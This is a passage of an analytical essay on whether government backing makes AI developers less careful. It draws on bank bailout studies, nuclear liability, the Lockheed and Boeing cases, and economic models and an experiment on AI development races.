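Trout considers the size condition certainly met until researchers can rule out more of the disasters that experts fear, such as a criminal using a model to make a biological weapon or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. Trout thinks the importance condition is becoming more likely to be met, because administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical. Trout concludes that charity hazard in the industry is growing. This is a judgement about incentives, and Trout gives no example of a developer that took less care because it expected a rescue.

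The conditions explain why a government would act after a disaster, but not why it would protect the owners of the company that caused it. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) models bank rescues. In the model, the strength of moral hazard depends on "bailout rents", the share of future profits that a rescue leaves to the owners of a failed bank.

Officials can announce that there will be no rescue, as David Sacks did in 2025, but they may later have good reasons to break their word. Chari and Kehoe (2013) study this problem in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*. Expecting a bailout worsens firms' incentives beforehand, so a government would like to rule bailouts out. Once firms are failing, however, it has an incentive to grant them. Investors who understand this will doubt an announcement that there will be no rescue.

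In October 2026 Bessent also dismissed the possibility that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*), the kind of danger that would make a rescue tempting. Schiff recalls that before 2008 the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman told Congress that the subprime mortgage trouble was contained, and later begged for a bailout. An investor who remembers this could reasonably ignore official reassurance.

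A developer has less reason to expect a bailout after an accident than after a market crash. Trout notes that a bailout becomes less likely if an AI disaster like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would probably bring a regulatory backlash, and treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive to an extent. Both can happen, though, as they did in the global financial crisis, when governments bailed out banks and the backlash that followed aimed to limit future bailouts. But a developer whose model had killed people would be asking for help while the public was still angry with it, so a cautious executive would not rely on a bailout.

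### Whether the people in charge respond

Even generous and reliable cover won't make a developer less careful if the people who run it ignore the cover. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident.

Trout uses this thought experiment to argue that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. It counts equally against the moral hazard argument. If executives would ignore an extra $20 billion at stake, they would presumably also ignore a government promise that reduced the amount at stake by $20 billion. People who believe they are building the most important technology in history may care very little about the size of a possible court judgment.

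The thought experiment is only a guess about two unusual men, and many other people influence how carefully a developer works. Finance chiefs watch the cost of borrowing, lawyers watch the company's exposure to lawsuits, and boards approve large commitments. If a law removed the company's liability for a certain kind of disaster, its lawyers would have one less reason to insist on more tests.

Trout draws on sociological research showing that managers often resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits. They usually hold their posts for only a few years, so a rare accident will probably happen after they have left. This gives them a reason to be careless whether or not the state backs the developer. It also suggests that backing affects precautions against rare disasters less than it affects borrowing, because interest payments fall due while the manager who agreed to them is still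 there.

### Carelessness with other causes

A backed developer that cuts corners might do the same without a patron.

Overconfidence can lead to the same choices as moral hazard. Suppose the developer in the example has no cover but believes that fast work carries a 3% chance of an accident, when the true figure is 6%. It values fast work at 50 − 0.03 × 250 = 42.5, the same as a realistic developer with half its losses covered. Both work fast, and an outsider who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. Withdrawing cover would make the realistic developer careful but would not affect the overconfident one, which has none.

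Trout expects overconfidence among AI developers for several reasons. The industry is young, it has not yet had a major accident to learn from, and venture capital rewards founders who take large risks. Another reason is a version of the winner's curse, the tendency for auctions to be won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

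Harm to outsiders is a separate cause of carelessness. If an accident does 1,000 of damage but the law makes the developer pay only 100, the developer works fast because it ignores the other 900. Economists call this an externality. A liability cap can create an externality, and the cap is then a form of state backing. But many externalities exist because victims cannot prove who hurt them or do not know that anyone did.

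Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a developer's customers from those that hurt third parties. If a chatbot gives a business false information, the developer may lose that customer, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem regardless of what the government covers. People who never bought the product can't put this pressure on the developer, so moral hazard should be most serious for rare disasters that mainly hurt them.

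Finally, reckless companies may be more likely to seek protection. If so, backed developers would take more risks than others even if backing hadn't changed their behaviour. Trout cites an American study of car insurance that separated this kind of selection from a change in behaviour. Safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and monitoring then made them 30% safer still. Nobody has made a similar measurement of AI developers' risk-taking before and after they gained a backer.

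Selection can also work the other way. Trout cites research finding that anxious people buy more insurance and overconfident people buy less. Similarly, a developer that lobbies to limit its liability may take the danger seriously. But government protection is usually free, so even an overconfident developer has little reason to refuse it.

### Franchise value and the value effect

Backing can also give a developer more to lose. Suppose the state covers half of the 250 loss, but the developer would also lose future government business worth 100 if it had an accident. An accident would now cost it 125 + 100 = 225. Careful work is worth 40 − 2.25 = 37.75 and fast work 50 − 13.5 = 36.5, so the developer works carefully again.

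If *F* is the future business that an accident would destroy, the developer works fast only when

Δ*p* × *V* > Δ*a* × [(1 − *s*) × *L* + *F*].

This is an example of franchise value. A government contract adds to *F* only if officials would cancel it after an accident. If they would renew it because the developer had become indispensable, *F* is zero and the developer goes back to working fast.

Franchise value also depends on what is most likely to destroy the company. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from an accident or from low profits. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than a rich company that could pay for all the harm it caused. If low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its lack of assets alone would predict, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout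 thinks many AI start-ups fear falling behind more than being sued.

Under some conditions, a promise of rescue makes a company more careful. In *Bank Bailouts* (working paper 1999, journal version 2003), Levy Yeyati and Cordella studied a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as an economic shock. They found that this policy creates a "value effect" that reduces risk-taking and outweighs the moral hazard.

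A bank that might fail through no fault of its own gains less from choosing its borrowers carefully. If the government removes the outside danger, the bank is more likely to benefit from its own caution. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski compare the bank to a passenger on a plane that is likely to crash, who has no reason to worry about the cholesterol in the meal unless someone hands out parachutes.

The value effect can also change the developer's choice. Suppose the prize of 100 pays out at once, while the 250 that an accident would cost consists of profits expected in later years. Suppose also that a market crash has a 30% chance of wiping out those profits anyway. An accident would then cost the developer 0.70 × 250 = 175 on average. Careful work is worth 38.25 and fast work 39.5, so the developer works fast. If the state promises to rescue the developer from a crash, but not from the consequences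 of its own accidents, an accident would again cost the full 250, and the developer works carefully.

AI developers are exposed to shocks that they do not control. Schiff writes that the sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of a scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its former chief executive. Testing at OpenAI or Anthropic could not have prevented the loss.

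Another developer's disaster would be a shock of the same kind. Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of companies that had been careful. Similarly, in Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's model, one bank's failure can bring down another, however well the second has managed its loans. They find that the promise of a rescue can reduce risk-taking when this contagion is likely and the rescue leaves little to the failed bank's owners.

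These results are the best reason to doubt that backing always makes developers less careful, but they depend on a rescue policy that no government has announced for AI. Officials would have to commit in advance and be able to tell bad luck from bad conduct. Telling them apart would be especially hard if a developer's own accident had started the crash. Developers today have a vague hope of rescue whether they fail through bad luck or bad conduct, so that hope could make them less afraid of their own mistakes as well as of bad luck.

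### Whether financial rescue affects safety

Repaying a developer's lenders does not pay for its accidents, but it could still make the developer less careful or, in some cases, more careful.

Suppose that losing the prize would leave the developer unable to repay its debts and cost its owners 50. The chance of losing is 60% with careful work and 50% with fast work. Careful work is now worth 7.5 (40 − 30 − 2.5) and fast work is worth 10 (50 − 25 − 15), so the fear of commercial failure makes the developer work fast. If the government promises to cover the 50, the values return to 37.5 and 35, and the developer works carefully.

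In this case protection from financial loss makes people safer, because it weakens the developer's drive to win, which was the source of the danger. There is some evidence that financial distress makes companies less safe. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, but this may be because they had too little money to spend on safety.

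The effect of a guarantee on lenders is harder to work out. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, show that it depends on whether lenders can see what the borrower is doing. In their model, a bank's loans return *R* with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. The bank can raise *q* by monitoring its borrowers, at a cost of ½*cq*². In a simple version, the bank borrows all its money and a perfectly safe lender would want 1 back for every 1 lent. There are three cases:

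- If lenders can see how careful the bank is, they charge it for every extra bit of risk, and it chooses *q* = *R*/*c*.
- If they cannot see this, they charge 1/*q* based on the care they expect, and the bank chooses *q* = (*R* − 1/*q*)/*c*.
- If the government guarantees the debt, lenders ask for only 1, and the bank chooses *q* = (*R* − 1)/*c*.

Suppose *R* is 6 and *c* is 6.25. If lenders can see the bank's conduct, a full guarantee cuts the chance of success from 96% to 80%. If they cannot, the guarantee raises the chance from about 75% to 80%, because cheaper borrowing lets the bank keep more of the reward for success.

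Lenders who finance data centres probably know little about how thoroughly a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. If they put no pressure on developers to be safe, guaranteeing a developer's debts would remove no such pressure, so it would probably do less damage to safety than the usual argument about moral hazard implies.

Two other results in the same model are less encouraging. A rescue that benefits shareholders or managers, and not only lenders, always makes the bank take more risk. And if a bank can choose how much to borrow, expecting a bailout leads it to borrow more and take greater risks. Cordella and colleagues note that bank capital rules can prevent this extra borrowing, but AI developers do not face such rules.

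More borrowing could make a developer less careful by reducing what its owners stand to lose in an accident. The owners may have 250 to lose if they fund the developer with their own money, but only 150 if guaranteed debt replaces much of that money. In the example, owners with 150 to lose would choose to work fast. A debt guarantee could therefore make a developer judgment-proof even if its terms don't cover accidents.

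### Harms that no state could pay for

Some possible AI disasters are too large for any compensation scheme. Tran writes that no single state could put right the worst cross-border harms, such as AI systems starting or escalating a war.

State backing cannot protect a developer from a disaster that threatens human survival, so moral hazard in the strict sense cannot occur in this case. The developer's executives would also be among the victims, so they have a personal reason for caution that no government could remove. If they take the risk anyway, more likely causes are overconfidence, the belief that a rival would otherwise do something worse, and the fact that a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it harms.

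Backing could still matter indirectly. Trout argues that work to prevent smaller catastrophes should also help prevent threats to human survival, to the extent that the two are correlated. For example, a developer that tests whether it can shut down a misbehaving model is protecting itself against both an expensive cyberattack and a permanent loss of control. If the developer skipped the test because the government had promised to pay for damage from a cyberattack, it would lose both protections.

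## Protected firms in banking, nuclear power and aircraft

In theory, state backing can make a company either less careful or more careful. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among AI developers, but economists have tried to measure it in banking, where thousands of firms report their losses every year and some have much stronger protection than others. Nuclear power and aircraft manufacturing have too few firms for such a study, but they resemble AI in a way that banking does not, because their accidents can kill people.

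### Banks that lost a guarantee

Local governments own Germany's savings banks, and the state used to guarantee the banks' debts as well. Private banks complained that the guarantees were unfair competition, and after a legal challenge the European Union ordered an end to them in July 2001. Because no crisis prompted the change, economists had an unusual chance to study how guarantees affect lending. Governments mostly grant guarantees during a crisis, which itself changes how banks lend.

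*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks to which the guarantee had never applied. It also used the accounts of the savings banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006 to calculate a credit score for each borrower. After the ruling, the savings banks cut off their riskiest customers. According to the 2012 draft, the average borrower's score improved by 7.7%, the average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the remaining customers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest. The 2010 draft put the interest rise at only 0.46 points, so that figure is less certain than the other two.

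A recession in 2002 and 2003 does not seem to have made every bank more cautious. The 2010 draft shows that the other German banks moved closer to insolvency over the same period, while the savings banks moved further from it. Savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 also changed the most. The evidence from the bond market is weaker. The extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds rose only from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the ruling, and bonds issued before the ruling kept their guarantee.

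The same ruling seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that the savings banks partly own. Their credit ratings and franchise value fell when they lost the guarantee, although they could still issue guaranteed bonds until 2005. Christa Hainz and colleagues found that the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers after the announcement, especially the banks that stood to lose the most franchise value. Removing protection can therefore lead a firm to take more risk if it also reduces the firm's franchise value.

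### Banks that expected a rescue

A rescued bank is in trouble by definition, so a simple comparison with other banks cannot show whether hopes of a rescue caused the trouble. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, address this problem using political conditions in German regions, which they argue affect whether a struggling bank gets new capital but not how much risk the bank takes. They estimated each bank's chance of a rescue partly from these conditions, then tested whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often.

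One study covers all recorded rescues and forced exits in German banking from 1995 to 2006. When a bank's expectation of rescue rose by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a low and a high expectation, its probability of distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. The estimate would be wrong if regional politics also influenced lending, which is quite possible at savings banks owned by local governments. The rescue money came from insurance funds run by banking associations, so the study is about reliance on rescue in general, not on taxpayers specifically.

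In their 2011 draft, Dam and Koetter also found that warnings from supervisors did not reduce moral hazard at banks. Action against a bank's managers, such as dismissal, did reduce it, and financial penalties had a smaller effect. This suggests that a promise of rescue is most dangerous when managers expect to keep their jobs.

Beginning in October 2008, the US Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions under the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Banks had to apply for the money, and Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, used data on the applications to study how the aid affected risk-taking. According to their 2012 draft, regulators approved 329 of the 416 applicants in the sample, leaving 87 rejected banks for comparison.

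Approved banks made riskier loans than rejected banks did, but they did not lend noticeably more. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with rejected banks. Their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6% relative to rejected banks, yet their risk of default rose by 21.4%. Regulatory ratios did not reveal the added risk because most of the shift happened within a single class of assets, where a bank could replace a safe mortgage with a risky one without worsening its ratios.

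Fifty-one banks were approved for government money but did not take it. Duchin and Sosyura compared such banks with similar ones that did, and found that risk increased by about as much in both groups. The banks that did not take the money had neither the cash nor the conditions attached to it, so the most likely cause is that approval led them to expect help in future. Approved banks also suffered larger losses on their loans and investments, which counts against the theory that they were just buying good assets cheaply during a panic.

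The rejected banks are an imperfect comparison, though. Regulators tended to turn down the weakest applicants, and a weak bank that has been refused capital may have to cut its risks to survive. Part of the gap could therefore come from rejected banks becoming more cautious. Duchin and Sosyura matched banks by financial condition to reduce this problem, but matching can't account for everything the regulators knew. In a later study of American bailouts from 1980 to 2014, described in Esade's *Risky business*, Del Viva and colleagues also concluded that bailouts encourage the rescued banks to take risks.

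### Competitors of protected banks

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, found instead that government guarantees "strongly increase the risk-taking of competitor banks". They found no evidence that guarantees made the protected banks themselves take more risk, except where those banks were publicly owned.

The 2010 draft of this study uses the accounts of more than 5,000 banks in thirty countries in 2003. Few guarantees are written down, so the economists relied on the rating agency Fitch's opinion of how likely each bank was to receive outside support. They treated the top rating as a certain rescue, the middle one as a 50% chance and the lowest as no chance. For each bank, they added up its competitors' market shares, weighting each share by that competitor's chance of rescue. Suppose a bank has two competitors. One has 40%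 of the market and is certain to be rescued, and the other has 20% and a 50% chance of rescue. The bank's score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A bank whose score was 0.1 higher had a problem-loan share 0.56 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average share was 2.82%. The proposed explanation is that a protected bank can borrow cheaply and so offer its customers better rates. Its competitors then earn less on each loan, so they have less future profit to lose and more need to gamble. The data fit this explanation, since banks with highly protected competitors also had lower interest margins.

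The draft's results for protected private banks go further than the cautiously worded published summary. Private banks that were more likely to be rescued had fewer problem loans and more capital than comparable banks, as one would expect if franchise value outweighed moral hazard. Publicly owned banks had more problem loans. But the study assumes every public bank would be rescued, so it cannot separate the effect of the guarantee from other effects of public ownership, such as political pressure to lend to favoured firms.

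The study is also limited to a single year. Fitch may have expected governments to support certain banks partly because those banks were well run, which would make protection look safer than it is. When the economists compared only banks within the same country, banks with protected competitors still had more problem loans, but no longer clearly had lower capital.

These findings conflict only in part. The German savings banks that became safer without their guarantee were publicly owned, and public ownership was the exception that Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found. Duchin and Sosyura's result is harder to reconcile with the rest, because their banks were private and still took more risk. One possible reason is that approval in 2008 suddenly revealed which banks the government would save, while a good Fitch rating in 2003 often reflected a long-standing advantage that had made the bank more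 valuable. There is some evidence that protection makes private firms careless, but it is mixed.

### Nuclear power and the liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe the public after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a maximum that the commission puts at $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors, so the two layers total about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the Act does not specify a source of funding.

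Besides the cap, shared liability and low insurance premiums also weaken an operator's incentive to take care. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $0.5 billion, and the 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion at $100 million each. An operator with a single reactor would pay only 1% of the damage it caused, and could spread the payment over several years. The annual premium for an average single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

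However, the operator would also lose its reactor, and the Act does not compensate it for that. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only about three months, and the cleanup cost around $1 billion. The harm to the public cost much less. The Congressional Research Service reports that no accident since 1957 has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. For the kinds of accidents that have happened, the owner's own losses give it a strong reason to be careful, and the cap does not reduce those losses. Sharing the cost also gives operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, though fear of tougher regulation was probably a stronger motive.

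Nobody knows whether Price-Anderson has made reactors more or less safe. It covers every commercial reactor in the country, so there is no unprotected group to compare them with, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal a trend. The Department of Energy (2023) asserts that its own indemnity for contractors under the Act supports safe practices. This is an assertion rather than a measurement, and the department depends on the arrangement to get its work done. Federal inspectors can also shut down a dangerous reactor, so a good safety record does not prove that the Act's liability cap is harmless.

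### Lockheed and Boeing

Lockheed came close to bankruptcy in 1971 because of its new civilian airliner, the TriStar. Cost overruns on a military transport plane had already weakened the company when Rolls-Royce, which was making the TriStar's engines, collapsed that February. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, and the Senate vote was 49 to 48. Lockheed repaid the loans by 1977, and the government made a profit from the fees it charged.

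The rescue let Lockheed continue with a bad investment. The TriStar competed with McDonnell Douglas's very similar DC-10 for a market too small for both, and Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on the plane before giving up. The failure was financial, and the TriStar had a good safety record. Lockheed also bribed Japanese officials to help sell the plane while the guarantee was in force, but it had been paying foreign officials since long before the rescue. None of this shows that the guarantee made Lockheed less careful about safety.

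Boeing is the more common cautionary example. In a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued against protecting AI companies as national champions. She pointed to Boeing's 1997 purchase of McDonnell Douglas, its last American competitor in large airliners. She said that without domestic competition, Boeing let its quality decline and became too important for the country to let it fail.

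Boeing's safety record got worse. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and in January 2024 a panel blew off another MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The government was lenient with Boeing in some respects. In 2021 the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting the company for deceiving regulators, in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

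But the link from champion status to carelessness is uncertain. Khan's agency had said in 1997 that it had no power to approve a harmful merger for the sake of a national champion, and that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor in airliners. After the crashes, US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. If Boeing's managers had expected the state to protect them from the consequences of an accident, they were mostly wrong.

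Competition explains the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at least as well as the lack of it. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner, and Boeing hurried to update the 737 instead of designing a new plane. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the new flight-control software involved in both crashes. It was also spending tens of billions of dollars to buy back its own shares, and the aviation regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's employees. Such delegation began as a way to reduce the number of staff the regulator needed, though it might also be a favour to a national champion.

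Airbus is the comparison that least fits Khan's argument. The French, German and Spanish governments own about a quarter of it and have lent it money to develop new aircraft, so it is at least as much a national champion as Boeing. But it has had no comparable series of failures. This suggests that Boeing's management and regulator contributed more to its failures than its status as a national champion did, although one company's good record cannot show that state backing is safe.

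### What carries over to AI

The bank studies are much better evidence than the stories of Lockheed and Boeing, but they measure only financial risk. They support the worry that an AI developer with guaranteed debts will borrow too much, and are only indirect evidence of how well it will test its models.

Banks also make small losses all the time, which lets economists detect modest changes in their behaviour. Suppose that state backing doubled each frontier developer's chance of causing a major accident from 1% to 2% a year. If the risks were independent, five developers would have a 36% chance of going ten years without a major accident, compared with 61% at the lower risk. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that backing was safe. Researchers would have to look for earlier signs, such as shorter testing periods or weaker security.

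Those signs could mislead too. Bank supervisors have legal powers, regular reports and agreed measures of capital, yet the approved American banks still looked safer while becoming riskier. AI developers have no equivalent of the capital ratio, and they choose many of their own safety tests. A developer could improve its results on the tests officials watch while taking more risk in areas nobody measures.

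It would also be hard to repeat the German experiment by announcing that no AI company will get a bailout. The savings banks lost a written guarantee, which the largest AI developers don't have, and most of the banks were small enough for the government to let them fail. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler regard that small size as an advantage of their study, because a very large bank might have kept an implied guarantee after losing the written one.

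## Racing: how backing changes competition between developers

State backing can make a developer hurry even if the state covers none of the cost of an accident. In the earlier example, a developer competing for a prize of 100 worked carefully, because speed would have gained it 10 on average and cost it 12.5 in extra accidents. If a government contract raises the prize to 150 and the developer still pays for its own accidents, speed gains it 15 and still costs 12.5. The developer now works fast, as it would for any prize above 125.

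When state backing increases what a developer can win, the developer takes more risk. This is not moral hazard, because nobody has taken over any of the developer's losses. A government that refuses to pay for accidents therefore removes the moral hazard but not the incentive created by a larger reward, which is the main way that contracts and help with foreign sales increase risk-taking.

A larger reward has this effect only if it depends on winning. A subsidy that every developer receives, whoever leads, gives none of them a new reason to overtake the others. The effect is also weaker if the winner would lose the prize after an accident, because the prize then adds to franchise value. If an accident destroyed the prize of 150 too, careful work would be worth 0.40 × 0.99 × 150 − 2.5 = 56.9 and fast work 0.50 × 0.94 × 150 − 15 = 55.5, so the developer would stay careful. It would choose fast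 work only if the prize exceeded about 169.

### Cheaper computing power

Much of the formal work on AI races follows *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each developer makes one final choice about safety, and the advantage of finishing first can lead it to give up some safety. They did not study state backing, but anything that makes finishing first more valuable should strengthen that incentive.

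*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds the price of computing power, which governments can influence directly. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner receives a prize of 1 if no developer causes a disaster. If any developer does, there is no prize and every developer suffers a loss, *d*.

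Three numbers determine whether cheaper computing power makes the race safer. α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power a developer spends on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve with each gain in performance. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are alike, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller.

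If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, the odds fall by 29%, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster drops to 86%. If θ is 0.5, that 90% chance rises to about 91%. Tax credits, cheap electricity and loan guarantees for data centres all lower the price of computing power, so their effect on safety depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

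Limits on liability would reduce *d*, which should make a developer spend less on safety, although Jensen and colleagues do not model a government that pays the disaster cost. They also fix the prize at 1, but their equations imply that doubling it would have the same effect on developers' choices as halving both the price of computing power and the disaster cost. In this model, part of the effect of a larger prize is therefore to weaken the incentive to spend on safety, as covering some of a developer's losses would.

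### How the government pays the reward

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines the prize itself. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Slowing down leaves more time for safety research, and a developer will accept another month's delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

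*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a prize share of 50%, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. A common rule that slowed all three equally would be worth adopting for a reduction of only 0.25%, because it would not change anyone's odds of winning and its benefit would be measured against the whole danger, whereas each developer alone counts only a third of the danger it adds.

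The results depend heavily on the prize share. With a prize share of 25%, developers put 8% of their computing power into more capable models, and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. At 50%, they put in half, and the probability is 75%. At 75%, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%.

These results suggest that the way a government pays may matter as much as the amount, although Gan does not model a patron. Suppose each developer's ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, which gives the baseline prize share of 50%. The government then adds 6. If it adds all 6 to the prize, the prize share rises to 9/12, or 75%, and the probability of catastrophe is 81%. If it instead gives each developer 2 regardless of who wins, the share falls to 3/12, or 25%, and the probability is 49%. The lower figure depends on the developers losing the money in a catastrophe,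 because a payment they kept would give them no reason to prevent one.

Rescues also affect the race by keeping competitors in it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. A government that saves a failing developer could therefore make the others race harder, even if the rescued company behaves no worse than before. Letting it fail could have the opposite effect, unless its staff and computing power went to a new competitor.

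The direction of the prize effect is more credible than its size, because none of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, the common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

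### When competitors hold back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Altman and Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced.

In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, up to a maximum of 1. Safety improves at a slower fixed speed, *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may happen that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. (These are different quantities from the α and β in Jensen's model.)

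What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which such disasters arrive:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they race.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better by slowing down even against a rival that never did.
- Between these values both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

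In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1. The two thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a hazard of 0.9 can sustain restraint. Their example does not include a government rescue. Suppose a government would put both firms back in business after half of all disasters, as if nothing had happened. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms lose their profits for good at a rate of only 0.45. That is below the lower threshold, so the fear of losing everything is no longer enough to sustain restraint.

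Doubling all profits does not change developers' incentive to race, because it also doubles what they would lose in a disaster. A patron increases the danger if it makes profits rise more steeply with capability, for example by reserving its largest contracts for the most capable model. If α rose from 2 to 3, the lower threshold would rise from 0.5 to 1, and a hazard of 0.9 would no longer be enough to sustain restraint.

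Some backing might make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh find that more patient firms are, if anything, more willing to hold back. A developer with secure, cheap finance may be more patient than one that must impress investors before its money runs out. The link to backing is an inference from their result, but it agrees with the earlier finding that fear of commercial failure can make a developer careless.

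Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is high enough to make restraint possible, but not very high, restraint lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short. A defence contract that kept a developer's best models classified could lengthen that delay.

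### An experiment with people

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people made the choices. The analysis covered 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company in a technology race against the other.

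In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each player got 50.

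Working unsafely created a risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had worked unsafely in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

A protector would remove this private risk, but the players' choices depended on it only slightly. From the second round on, they chose unsafe work 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference.

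Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always worked safely would each finish with 59 points. Two who always worked unsafely would each have 68 before any setback, which is worth 61.2 on average if the maximum setback risk is 10% and 6.8 if it is 90%. A player facing a safe opponent needed only one unsafe round out of nine to win. Even with the 90% maximum, that strategy carried a setback risk of only 10% and was worth 99.4 points on average, so some unsafe work made sense at every risk level.

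Even the difference between the 10% group and the others is uncertain. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum risk. The differences between risk levels were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. At face value, cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 10% increased unsafe work by about eight percentage points, but more than half of all choices were unsafe even with hardly any protection.

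The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A developer might likewise cut its testing after a rival did, whether or not either had a backer.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players worked safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of unsafe work by about a quarter in one regression, but the effect was not statistically significant in a similar one. If the player had just worked unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimated effect of a lead was to increase those odds. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

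The rules also favoured risk-taking by the player who was behind. A loser could not suffer a setback, so someone far behind took on extra risk by working unsafely only if it led to a win or a tie. That player resembled a judgment-proof company, which has little left to lose. Because no outsiders could be hurt, the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful if their accidents endangered others.

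### The same race with language models

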